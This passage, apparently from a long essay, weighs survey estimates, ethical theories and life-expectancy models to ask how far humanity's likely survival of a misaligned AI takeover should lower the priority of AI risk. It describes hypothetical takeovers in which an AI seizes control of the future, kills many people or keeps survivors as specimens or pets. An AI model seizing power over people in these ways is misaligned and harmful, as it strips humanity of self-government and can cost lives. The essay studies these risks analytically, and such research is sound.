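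The definitions have also changed between estimates. In his first figures, Greenblatt did not count an AI as killing people if it froze everyone's brain and revived them later, or if it let everyone live a normal lifespan but did not let civilisation continue afterwards. An AI that peacefully prevented people from having children would therefore have killed nobody by that definition, but would have caused extinction by Redwood Research's later definition, which covers the 300 years after a takeover. This change may explain part of the difference between his estimates.

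One extreme scenario in Denkenberger's poll on the meaning of "doom" was an AI that keeps about a thousand people in a space station forever. Humanity would survive, though more than 99.9999% of people now alive would die.

### Why the surveys cannot supply the answer

Surveys reach far more people than these discussions, but the best-known ones ask a different question. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the latest published edition of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues took part, and each received one of three similar questions:

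- How likely are future AI advances to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"? The median answer was 5%.
- How likely is human inability to control advanced AI to cause such an outcome? The median was 10%.
- How likely are AI advances to cause it within the next 100 years? The median was 5%.

Each question combines extinction with disempowerment, so the answers say nothing about how many takeovers people would survive. To see why, let T be a respondent's probability of takeover and e the probability that everyone dies if it happens. Leaving aside other causes, the respondent's answer should be

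(T × e) + (T × (1 − e)) = T

and e drops out. Suppose two researchers both answer 25%. One expects extinction in nine out of ten takeovers, and so gives 22.5% to extinction and 2.5% to survival without power. The other expects extinction in one out of ten and gives the same two numbers the other way round. The survey would record no difference between them.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, acknowledges the problem in AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ* on its methods. She sees some evidence that respondents gave only a small share of the probability to literal extinction. Some wrote about other risks in open-ended answers, and in her experience AI researchers more often raise concerns other than extinction. These observations are weak evidence that researchers expect people to survive a takeover, because many of the other concerns, such as inequality or misinformation, do not involve a takeover.

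The answers are also unstable. The second question covers only extinction or disempowerment caused by losing control of AI, so it should have a lower probability than the first, which covers any way AI could cause them. But its median was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but Grace and her colleagues randomly assigned respondents to the questions, so the wording probably explains much of the gap.

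Changing the answer format can have a far larger effect. AI Impacts describes an experiment in which researchers gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to state the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than answers given in percentages. Grace knows of only one such result and doubts that it undermines her survey, since many of her respondents gave answers well above 5%.

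Some surveys ask about extinction alone. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting project in which AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Specialists in existential risk gave 4.75%, and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave 0.38%. Dividing the AI experts' 3% by the 5% from the combined question doesn't give extinction's share of the danger, because the two surveys asked different people about different periods, and neither asked about takeover.

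Even within one survey, dividing the median probability of extinction from takeover by the median probability of takeover could mislead. Suppose three respondents put takeover at 10%, 20% and 60%, and extinction from takeover at 9%, 2% and 6%. The medians are 20% and 6%, which suggests that 30% of takeovers lead to extinction. But the respondents' own ratios are 90%, 10% and 10%, so the median respondent expects extinction in only 10% of takeovers. A useful survey would have to ask each respondent directly what share of people would survive a takeover, and say whether copies of people count as survivors.

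The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) compares forecasts person by person, though for another purpose. In May and June 2026, the institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of people within five years. The median probability by 2100 was 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. With rapid progress, the median expert attributed to AI about two-thirds of the risk of a catastrophe this deadly from any cause.

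This question has the opposite weakness to the combined one. It would exclude a takeover that killed nobody, but would include a war in which humans used AI weapons and stayed in charge. It also puts the death of a tenth of humanity in the same category as the death of everyone.

### Who answers

Many surveys of people who worry about AI also have a selection problem. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the range was 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, not only AI.

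People who choose to work on a danger tend to think it is serious, as the organisers acknowledged. A critic added that the guests came mostly from one cluster of opinion, which he thought represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. Publishing only the answers of guests who agreed to publication may have skewed the result further, in an unknown direction.

The attendees' comments are more informative about survival than the median is. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another expected most of the extinction risk to come from events such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. Some did not count it as disempowerment if humanity's values still shaped the future through a successor species. So even within this small group, people who gave the same number could have had quite different futures in mind.

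*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at a Harvard event about AI risk answered a version of the first question from the researchers' survey. Before the event began, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers. Self-selection probably explains much of the difference, but the wording also differed slightly, the audience chose from ranges instead of giving a number, and AI had advanced a great deal in the two years between the surveys.

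The researchers' survey has less of this problem. Its organisers invited about 20,000 authors without mentioning risk and paid those who took part, about 15% of those invited. AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI. Their median answer was still 5%, so the result is not explained by worried people choosing to respond. But the question combined extinction with disempowerment, so the answers don't give a separate probability for each, and they are now three years old.

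Denkenberger's December 2025 forum polls separated mass loss of life from disempowerment, but very few people answered. Of the 21 people who defined doom, 80% left out disempowerment. Even if they had been a random sample of forum readers, the share among all readers could easily have been anywhere from 60% to 92%. Only 12 people estimated the chance that AGI would lead to a catastrophe with mass loss of life, and between five and seven estimated the chance of disempowerment without such a catastrophe. The median was 15% for both questions.

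Those medians don't support the idea that people would survive about half of takeovers, because the catastrophe question also covered disasters in which AI never took control, and the two groups of respondents differed. With 12 answers, the median of a wider group could plausibly be anywhere between the third-lowest and third-highest answers.

Denkenberger's own answers are more informative than the medians because they come from one person using one set of definitions. He gave 15% to a catastrophe with mass loss of life and 60% to disempowerment without such a catastrophe. His p(doom) is therefore 15% if doom requires mass death and 75% if it includes a peaceful and permanent loss of control.

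## Ethical theory: how much value is lost if humans survive without control

Whether a peaceful and permanent loss of control should count as doom depends on how bad it would be, which forecasts can't settle. Premise 4 is that AI risk matters mainly because AI could kill everyone. The main reply is that nearly all possible value lies in the cosmic endowment, so a takeover that spares Earth would lose almost as much value as one that doesn't.

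### The cosmic endowment reply

The reply goes back to Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, which estimates how many lives the nearby universe could support. The Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom supposes that computers built around each star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷. The number of human minds that could run at once is then

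10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

Bostrom estimates that if each life lasts about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10³⁸ possible lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. His more cautious estimate assumes ten billion people with ordinary bodies around each star, and still gives a loss of more than 10 trillion possible lives per second.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, although these numbers seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny part of what they offer, whereas an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. He calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Ord's later estimate, that each year of delay loses one part in 5 billion, would raise this to about 50 million years.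 Bostrom says reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who want the greatest total wellbeing.

Bostrom later proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A future in which an AI conserves humans as we conserve pandas is not an OK outcome, so under maxipok the humans' survival does not count in its favour.

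To see how little survival matters on this view, suppose that value is linear and that a future under human control would be worth V. An AI takes over, makes nothing of value, and leaves humanity a billionth of the resources. The loss is

V − V/1,000,000,000 = 0.999999999 V

Extinction would lose V, so survival saves only a billionth of it. Even that is generous, because a billionth of the endowment is about 20 galaxies. If people kept only the Solar System, they would have one of the roughly 10²² star systems that Forethought counts as accessible. Someone who accepted these assumptions would have almost exactly the same reason to prevent a takeover even if they were certain that everyone would survive it.

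In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says that whether humans end up in an alien zoo or die out matters little compared with securing the cosmic endowment. Shulman replies that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares suspects that people would change their minds if they thought about it longer, but neither has evidence about that. Christiano's reasons for caring about AI risk don't depend on the enormous size of the cosmic endowment. He considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10% or 90%, and he also wants humanity to build a flourishing civilisation.

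Bostrom's argument allows for goods other than pleasure, such as friendship, beauty and noble character, as long as their value grows in proportion to the number of people who enjoy them and later lives count as much as earlier ones. He thinks the conclusion holds even if only one significant part of what is good grows in this way.

### Whether value is linear

Forethought tests the intuition behind bounded value by imagining a choice between a guaranteed "common-sense utopia", its happy world of a hundred billion people, and a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. Forethought thinks that, by ordinary intuitions, no future would be good enough to justify the gamble.

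Refusing the gamble implies only that the utopia is worth more than a thousandth of the best possible future, but that is far more than it would be worth if value grew linearly with population. If ten billion people could live around each of 10²² stars, the best possible future would have 10³² people, and a utopia of a hundred billion would have only 10⁻²¹ of its value. Someone with linear values should therefore take the gamble even if the chance of the larger future were one in a billion billion.

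A simple formula shows how a ceiling changes the result. Let N be the number of people living excellent lives at any time, and let

V(N) = N / (N + 10 billion)

be the share of the highest possible value that they achieve. Ten billion people reach half of the ceiling, and each further billion adds less than the one before. The choice of ten billion is arbitrary, and a higher number would make Earth's share smaller.

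| People living excellent lives | Share of possible value, bounded | Share of possible value, linear |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00001% | 10⁻²⁹ |
| 8 billion | 44% | 8 × 10⁻²³ |
| 100 billion | 91% | 10⁻²¹ |
| 10²³, using a billionth of the endowment | Almost 100% | 10⁻⁹ |

With this formula, an AI could take nearly the whole universe and humanity could still achieve most of the possible value. That would support premise 4, but only if the survivors lived well. A thousand people confined to a space station would achieve almost nothing, and eight billion people in bleak shelters would achieve much less than 44%. A superintelligence would have the resources to give everyone an excellent life, but one that kept humans as specimens might have no reason to.

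If many happy aliens exist, someone who believes value has a ceiling might also have to act much like someone with linear values, as Forethought points out. Suppose that 10⁴⁰ happy beings already live elsewhere. Total value is then so close to the ceiling that humanity can add only a tiny amount. Over such a small range the curve is almost a straight line, so 10³² extra people add about 10²¹ times as much value as a hundred billion do. Because the value of adding people depends on how many happy people there have already been, the value of saving people today also depends on how many people were happy in ancient Egypt, which seems absurd.

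Someone who accepts the ceiling could apply it only to civilisations that began on Earth. This would restore Earth's large share, but it is hard to see why happiness should count differently depending on which planet a civilisation came from.

### Whether the future is all or nothing

Under Maxipok, every outcome is either OK or not. Bostrom has said the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. Forethought argues against the view that futures divide this way, which it calls Dichotomy.

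One reason to believe in Dichotomy is that a reasonably good civilisation might keep improving until it was nearly perfect. On this view, a society that achieved 1% of the possible value would eventually achieve 90%. Forethought's counterexample is an immortal dictator with total power, who might discover what was morally best and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. A superintelligence could likewise understand human ethics perfectly and still pursue other goals.

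Wealth might push people towards good uses of resources. Once people own whole galaxies, another star adds little to their comfort, so they might spend nearly everything on their moral aims. But some selfish desires have no limit, such as a wish to live as long as possible or to own more stars than anyone else. People's moral aims could also be mistaken, leading them, for example, to fill galaxies with temples to a god who doesn't exist.

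Dichotomy could also be true if the best use of resources were vastly better than almost any other. Forethought calls this ideal good "valorium". If it were a thousand times as valuable as the alternatives, a pleasant future without it would be close to worthless by comparison. The evidence from human experience is mixed, and Forethought remains agnostic. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But brightness and loudness seem to increase much more slowly than the physical intensity of light and sound, and pleasure may behave the same way.

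Even if valorium exists, the future could fall between the extremes, because different groups might control different parts of the universe. If one group used 30% of the resources to make valorium and the others made nothing worthwhile, the future would achieve about 30% of its possible value. This division might last forever, because attackers would have to cross enormous distances, and defenders could surround their stars with dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted.

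This matters if humanity can bargain for a large share. If value is linear in resources, keeping 10% of the endowment would preserve 100 million times as much value as keeping a billionth. But an AI that was only slightly kind would not give up 10%, and if AIs largely kept such a bargain, Redwood Research would not call the result a takeover. The division of resources is therefore a good objection to maxipok, but it gives little support to the argument from likely survival.

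The objection does affect what else deserves attention. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* imagines a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make all future civilisation 5% less valuable. Forethought's formula for the good that an action does by preventing catastrophe covers only the first effect. The full version adds a term for changes in how good the future is if no catastrophe happens:

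(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

Here Kₓ is the expected value of a future without catastrophe if the action goes ahead. Creating the world government changes expected value by

(1 − 0.99) × K_b + 1 × (0.95 K_b − K_b) = −0.04 K_b

Following maxipok means choosing the world government, even though it makes the future worse on average. A plan to prevent AI takeover could also make the future worse on average if it gave a few people permanent power over everyone else.

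### What an AI-run universe would be worth

The calculations so far are based on the assumption that an AI would create nothing of value. But most of the people in Bostrom's larger estimate would be computer simulations, and his arithmetic would be the same if the minds were AIs. An AI that killed every human might still create an enormous number of conscious beings with good lives.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should not assume that aligned AIs would create more value than unaligned ones. Aligned AIs might be more likely to be conscious, or more eager to create other conscious beings, but both claims need evidence. The author suspects that people reach them by picturing an AI that only wants paperclips.

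Forethought notes, about resources in general, that nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but that this doesn't mean nearly all likely ones are. General Motors, for example, reliably makes working cars, though most arrangements of matter are not working cars. The same reasoning applies here. AI systems learn from human writing, so what a superintelligence builds would not be a random sample of everything it could build.

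On the other hand, an AI that takes over is not a typical AI. Forethought's comparison of human and AI takeovers finds that today's AIs live up to human moral standards better than humans do, but it warns against comparing an average AI with an average human. An AI's willingness to seize power is evidence against its having good values, though it might still care about the welfare of other AIs.

Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, goes further in a guest post for Forethought. He argues that humanity should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, and that this would be much better than keeping humans in control. If he is right, the future's value does not depend on human control. But his proposal requires people to choose AIs with the right kind of values, which does not happen in a takeover by misaligned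 AI.

A little algebra separates the worth of an AI-run universe from the question of survival. Let a be the value an AI creates with each unit of resources, compared with what humans would create, and let s be the share humans keep. With linear value, the losses are

Nobody survives: 1 − a

Humans survive: (1 − s) × (1 − a)

If a is 0.2, a takeover that kills everyone loses 80% of the possible value, and one that leaves humans a billionth loses 0.8 billionths of it less. For any a below 1, survival reduces the loss by the fraction s. The possibility that AIs would create value is therefore a reason to worry less about takeover as a whole, but human survival still makes almost no difference to the loss.

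The exception is when a is almost exactly 1. Replacing humans with AIs would then lose nothing in the long run, so the main harm would be the deaths of people alive today. An exact match would be a remarkable coincidence, but someone who had no idea whether humans or AIs would use the universe better might treat the expected difference as zero. For that person, premise 4 would be true and likely survival would matter a great deal.

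The AI's universe could also be worse than an empty one if the AI ran huge numbers of simulated workers who suffer, or created suffering to threaten a rival. If a were −0.1, takeover would lose 110% of the value of a good future. A few surviving humans on a pleasant Earth would hardly change that total.

Suffering is a particular problem for the view that value is bounded. Forethought describes a future in which all the resources of the Solar System support beings in constant agony. It then considers a gamble that would either painlessly end civilisation before the agony begins or make this hell ten times as large. It seems fairly plausible that someone should accept the gamble only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%, which implies that ten times as much agony is ten times as bad. If so, there may be a limit to how good happiness can make the future but no limit to how bad suffering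 can make it.

Some ethical theories put a low limit on how good the future can be but no limit on how bad. On these theories, if a single happy planet is close to the best possible future, a universe of 10²² star systems devoted to suffering is more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a one-in-10²² chance of that outcome would then make humanity's survival bad on average. Forethought takes this as a reason to doubt such theories. For anyone who accepts them, the chance that a takeover leads to vast suffering would matter far more than the chance that humans survive it.

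### How long the future would last

The cosmic endowment matters only if civilisation lasts long enough to use it. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think existential risk is very high should expect a fairly short future. In his simplest model, each century of human existence has the same value v, and each carries the same probability r of extinction. The expected value of the future is

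v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, but nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

Suppose that someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, leaving later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, which includes this century and everything expected after it, so the gain is

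f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%, and even eliminating it is worth only one century.

Thorstad then changes the model's assumptions to favor reducing risk. If each century's value grows with the square of time, a 10% reduction in this century's risk is worth 49,950 centuries like the present one when risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5 when risk is 20%. If value stays constant but the 10% reduction applies to every future century, it is worth five-ninths of a century at 20% risk. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) quotes Thorstad as saying that existential threats still deserve to be taken seriously.

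A much larger future is possible if the danger is temporary. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. He compares a 20% daily chance of dying that lasts for one weekend with the same chance lasting all year. Someone facing the dangerous weekend should try hard to survive it, but someone facing the dangerous year will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left. The value of reducing this century's risk by 10%, from a starting level of 20%, depends on how long the danger lasts and how low the risk falls afterwards:

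| Length of dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% per century | Later risk of 0.01% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far and so soon. He finds little detail behind the hope that humanity will become wiser. He gives more weight to an economic argument that richer societies will spend more on safety, but replies that new technology, including safety technology, can create new dangers. For instance, a machine that could deflect asteroids from Earth could also send them towards it.

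He leaves out, except in a footnote, the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period. A reader of Riley Harris's summary of the paper objected that this is the main reason most people believe the danger is temporary. Another reader defended the omission, saying that rejecting the idea would need a long separate argument. The omission matters a great deal here because a superintelligence that did what humans wanted could guard against pandemics and war, keep backup copies of itself and check that its goals had not changed. If that is possible, preventing a takeover could secure a very long future.

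Thorstad's critics also say that he pays too little attention to uncertainty about which model is right. A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to his work, finds this a striking gap. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the danger will last 50 centuries, and gives a 1% chance to its lasting two centuries and then falling to 0.01% per century. The expected value of the 10% reduction is

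0.99 × 0.1v + 0.01 × 160v ≈ 1.7v

which is 17 times what the more likely model gives. This is a good objection if one accepts large expected values that depend on unlikely possibilities, though some philosophers distrust reasoning of that kind.

If the future is short, premise 4 looks stronger. Humanity would probably never reach most of the endowment, so an AI that took it would deprive people of much less. If people survived but their lives were half as good, half the value of the future would be lost, compared with all of it if everyone died. Taken literally, the simple model could even favour a takeover. If an AI reduced extinction risk from 20% to 0.1% per century but made people's lives only a tenth as good, their future would still be worth about 100v, compared with 4v for a free humanity. Anyone who finds that result unacceptable must think that freedom has a value the model leaves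 out.

### Losing self-government

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if humans were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that humanity should reject this future even if the owners are kind. Sparrow draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are free only if nobody dominates them. A master who has the power to interfere in a servant's choices at will dominates the servant, even without ever using that power. People subject to interference are free only if they can effectively contest it, as citizens can by voting out or overthrowing a government.

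People could not overthrow a superintelligence, so they would depend on its continued goodwill. They might flatter it or avoid plans that could annoy it, much as employees do with an unpredictable boss. Sparrow argues that even an AI that never wanted to harm anyone would leave people unfree, because it could harm them if it changed its mind.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same reasoning would give people reason to hope that a perfectly good God doesn't exist, since God would have even more power over them. Luck also imagines humanity becoming corrupt and deciding to conquer every alien civilisation. A superintelligence that could overrule humans to prevent this would be better than one that could not. Parents have a similar power over children, and removing it completely would harm the children.

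Luck thinks people should want as much freedom as is compatible with stopping them from doing serious wrong. This is a persuasive objection to the claim that domination is always bad overall. But it applies only to a ruler that interferes for the right reasons, and Luck is not confident that even a friendly AI would do so. A misaligned AI that took power for its own ends would be much less likely to.

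In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) takes the stricter position that no reward can make up for losing autonomy. He imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and makes such good decisions that people gradually stop making their own. He compares these people to the "happy slaves" whom American slave owners described when defending slavery. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, explained that enslaved people sang most when they were most unhappy.

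That history is a strong reason to distrust rulers who claim that their subjects are content. It doesn't show that autonomy outweighs everything else, because those subjects were also suffering terribly. Someone could believe that permanent subjection is a grave wrong and still much prefer it to the death of their children. Losing self-government can therefore make a takeover very bad even if everyone survives, but survival still matters.

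Sparrow and Krook both object even to powerful AIs that are on humanity's side. Their arguments are reasons not to build any superintelligence, and are less useful for judging how much more to fear a misaligned one.

### The share of value lost on each view

These percentages are shares of the value of a future that humans control and use well. In the linear cases, survivors keep a billionth of the resources. In the bounded cases, the AI creates nothing of value, and the number of survivors comes from the earlier example. The 40% weight for self-government is only an illustration.

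| View | Loss if humans survive without control | Loss if nobody survives |
|---|---|---|
| Linear value, AI's universe worthless | 99.9999999% | 100% |
| Linear value, AI's universe 20% as good | Just under 80% | 80% |
| Linear value, AI's universe exactly as good | 0% | Almost 0%, apart from the deaths of people alive today |
| Linear value, AI's universe bad on balance (a = −0.1) | Just under 110% | 110% |
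| Bounded value, 100 billion people living excellent lives | 9% | 100% |
| Bounded value, 8 billion people living excellent lives | 56% | 100% |
| Bounded value, 1,000 people in a space station | Almost 100% | 100% |
| Short future on Earth, survivors' lives half as good | 50% | 100% |
| Only life on Earth counts, and self-government is 40% of its value | 40% | 100% |
| No reward makes up for lost autonomy | A grave loss however well people live, with no exact figure | 100% |

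## Calculations: how far likely survival lowers the priority

A simple formula can combine forecasts of deaths with a view about what else a takeover would destroy:

expected loss = T × [w × k + (1 − w) × v]

T is the chance of takeover, k is the share of people it would kill, and v is the share of humanity's long-term value it would destroy. Present deaths get a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and the long term gets 1 − w. On a strictly person-affecting view w is 1, while for someone who cares almost entirely about the cosmic endowment it is close to 0.

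Suppose an AI takeover has a 20% chance of happening and would kill half of humanity and destroy all long-term value. If killing everyone and destroying all long-term value count as equal losses, the expected loss is 0.20 × (0.25 + 0.50) = 0.15. If the takeover would kill everyone, the expected loss is 0.20, so the survival of half of humanity lowers it by a quarter.

### Half killed or nine-tenths killed

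Christiano made a similar comparison in the discussion of Soares's 2023 essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, where he said that a 50% chance of a misaligned AI killing everyone was practically as alarming as a 95% chance. A critic found this puzzling, since the second seemed almost twice as bad. Christiano then said that he found losing control of the future with a 50% chance of dying about 70% as alarming as losing control with a 90% chance of dying.

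He did not use the formula above, but it shows what weight his answer implies. If all long-term value is lost either way, the losses from a takeover are:

| Weight on present deaths (w) | Loss if 50% die | Loss if 90% die | First loss as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Christiano's 70% corresponds to a weight of about 0.7 on present deaths, while his critic's intuition corresponds to one near 1. So two people can agree on every forecast and still disagree about how reassuring a lower death toll should be.

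The bottom row changes if value is bounded and survivors live well. Under the bounded formula used earlier, in which ten billion people living excellent lives reach half of the possible value, four billion survivors would preserve 29% of the possible value and 800 million would preserve 7%. If the AI held the population at those levels, the loss with four billion survivors would be 77% as large as the loss with 800 million, even for someone who gave present deaths no weight.

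Christiano also thought the whole difference was small compared with other disagreements, such as whether a takeover could really happen. The arithmetic supports this, since going from 50% killed to 90% killed multiplies the expected loss by at most 1.8, while going from a 5% chance of takeover to Shlegeris's 35% multiplies it by seven.

The critic's better argument was that if the world halts AI indefinitely, everyone now alive will still die, mostly of old age. People might therefore prefer a takeover that gave them a 50% chance of death and a 50% chance of a long, happy life under a slightly kind AI. The formula leaves this out because it counts the deaths that a takeover would cause, but not how long the same people would otherwise have lived.

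If we count years of life instead of deaths, the effect of a takeover depends on how long survivors live as well as how many there are. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without advanced AI. If a takeover kills half of them and the rest live another 40 years, the average falls to 20. If it kills 90%, the average falls to 4. But if the AI gives survivors 1,400 years each, the averages are 700 and 140, both far above 40.

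Another participant replied that slight kindness would not guarantee survivors a small utopia. An AI could have other, stronger preferences about humans, and it might spare them as part of a bargain rather than out of kindness. Christiano agreed on both points. The critic also found the prospect unattractive, because an AI with a faint wish to protect weaker beings might have an equally faint wish to exercise arbitrary power over them. The critic thought death might be preferable to taking that risk.

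### Bostrom's case for accepting a high risk

Bostrom bases his 2026 paper on the same comparison with ageing. He compares building superintelligence to the choice facing a heart patient who will soon die without a dangerous operation, and he rejects the common analogy with Russian roulette.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Average life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median person is a little over 30, so he gives people 40 more years without superintelligence. A superintelligence that did what its makers intended might cure ageing. People of all ages would then have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of 1 / 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

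(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, launching it would lengthen the average life only if the risk were no higher than 33%.

Because a misaligned superintelligence might leave people alive, Bostrom puts the highest tolerable chance of one at "plausibly as high as 100%". He does not calculate how survival would change his results, but his model extends easily. Let V be the average number of years that people live after a takeover, counting those it kills as zero. Launching now then raises life expectancy when

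(1 − x) × 1,400 + x × V > 40

x < 1,360 / (1,400 − V)

where x is now the chance of takeover. If half of humanity dies and the survivors live another 40 years, V is 20 and the limit rises from 97.1% to 98.6%. It reaches 100% when V is 40, because even a certain takeover would then leave the average person with as many years as they have now. With half of humanity dead, each survivor would need 80 years. Bostrom's 100% therefore requires either very few deaths or survivors who live much longer than people do today.

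The 100% figure has another problem. Bostrom limits the paper to "mundane" considerations and sets aside simulations, aliens and trade between superintelligences, which are some of the main reasons to expect an AI to spare people. Greenblatt later put the chance that an AI would care enough by itself at only 35%, and the chance that some kind of trade would give it a reason at 75%. Christiano also considers such trades more important than kindness. A reader who keeps to the paper's limits should therefore expect fewer survivors than these researchers do.

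### What survivors receive

The limit on x determines whether launching is better than never launching. The priority of preventing takeover depends instead on how much people lose when the risk from launching rises by one percentage point. In the extended model, this loss is 0.01 × (1,400 − V) years per person.

The same extension changes Bostrom's calculation of how long to wait. He supposes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying at the usual rate. If p₀ is the risk today, r is the rate at which it falls, m₀ is the present yearly death rate (1/40) and m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), the best delay is

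t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. To allow for survivors, multiply p₀ by (1 − V/1,400). The last column of the table assumes a 50% risk of takeover today that falls by 5% a year.

| What happens after a takeover | Average years per person (V) | Years lost per percentage point of risk | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 0 | 14.0 | 8.8 years |
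| Half die, survivors live 40 years | 20 | 13.8 | 8.5 years |
| Nobody dies, everyone lives 40 years | 40 | 13.6 | 8.2 years |
| 90% die, survivors live 1,400 years | 140 | 12.6 | 6.7 years |
| Half die, survivors live 1,400 years | 700 | 7.0 | None |

Survival alone makes very little difference to the priority of AI risk. Even if the AI spared every person on Earth, the expected loss from a percentage point of takeover risk would be 97% as large as if it killed everyone. Almost all of the loss is the 1,360 extra years that a well-behaved superintelligence would have provided. The loss falls by half only when survivors get those years too.

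An AI might or might not extend people's lives. One that cared about people's wishes could cure ageing with a tiny share of its resources. One that left humanity alone on a reserved planet would not cure ageing, although people might eventually do so themselves if the AI allowed the research. An AI keeping people as specimens for a future buyer could freeze them, and it is hard to say how many years of life that should count as.

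The table also treats every year of life as equally good. If half of humanity died and the survivors lived 1,400 years at a tenth of the quality of ordinary life, V would be 70, each percentage point of risk would mean a loss of 13.3 years, and the best delay would be 7.8 years. If the survivors' lives were as bad as ordinary life is good, V would be −700, each percentage point would mean a loss of 21 years, and the best delay would be almost 17 years. One reader of Bostrom's paper objected that he neglects this possibility, and suggested that permanent servitude might be a typical result of nearly getting alignment right. Bostrom's formulas would work with negative values for life, but he uses only positive ones.

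### When survival itself matters more

Survival has a small effect because 40 years is much less than 1,400. Anything that makes the 1,400 years less valuable makes ordinary survival count for more.

Discounting has the largest effect. Bostrom's medium discount rate is 3% a year, a pure preference for earlier benefits that he applies separately from the chance of dying. At that rate, 1,400 expected years are worth 1 / (1/1,400 + 0.03), or about 32.6 years now. An ordinary 40 years are worth 1 / (1/40 + 0.03), or 18.2 years. A takeover in which half die and the rest live ordinary lives leaves the average person with 9.1 discounted years, which is 28% of what a successful launch would give. Survival therefore lowers the expected loss from takeover risk by 28%, compared with 1.4% without discounting.

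| Value of life after a successful launch | Reduction in the cost of takeover risk if half survive and live ordinary lives |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, no discounting | 1.4% |
| 1,400 years, 3% discount rate, life twice as good as now | 14% |
| 1,400 years, 3% discount rate, life as good as now | 28% |
| 60 years, no discounting | 33% |

With a 3% discount rate, a 50% starting risk and no improvement in the quality of life, the best delay falls from 15.3 years to 8.9 if half of humanity would survive a takeover. This drop is substantial, so likely survival is a good reason for someone who cares mainly about the next few decades to give AI risk a lower priority.

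People may also value their later years less even without discounting. Bostrom points out that few would bet their lives on a coin toss to double the time they have left. He models this by making the value of a life proportional to its length raised to a power, typically 0.74. By that measure, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40, instead of 35 times. If half of humanity survived a takeover and lived lives of ordinary length, the expected loss from takeover risk would still fall by less than 4%.

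In his more elaborate models, he expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, because researchers can then study the real system. In many of his cases, the best policy is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years. He also thinks old, ill or poor people have reason to want AGI launched earlier than young and comfortable people do. None of these models includes a separate outcome in which a misaligned AI takes over and people live on.

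### Objections to counting only the living

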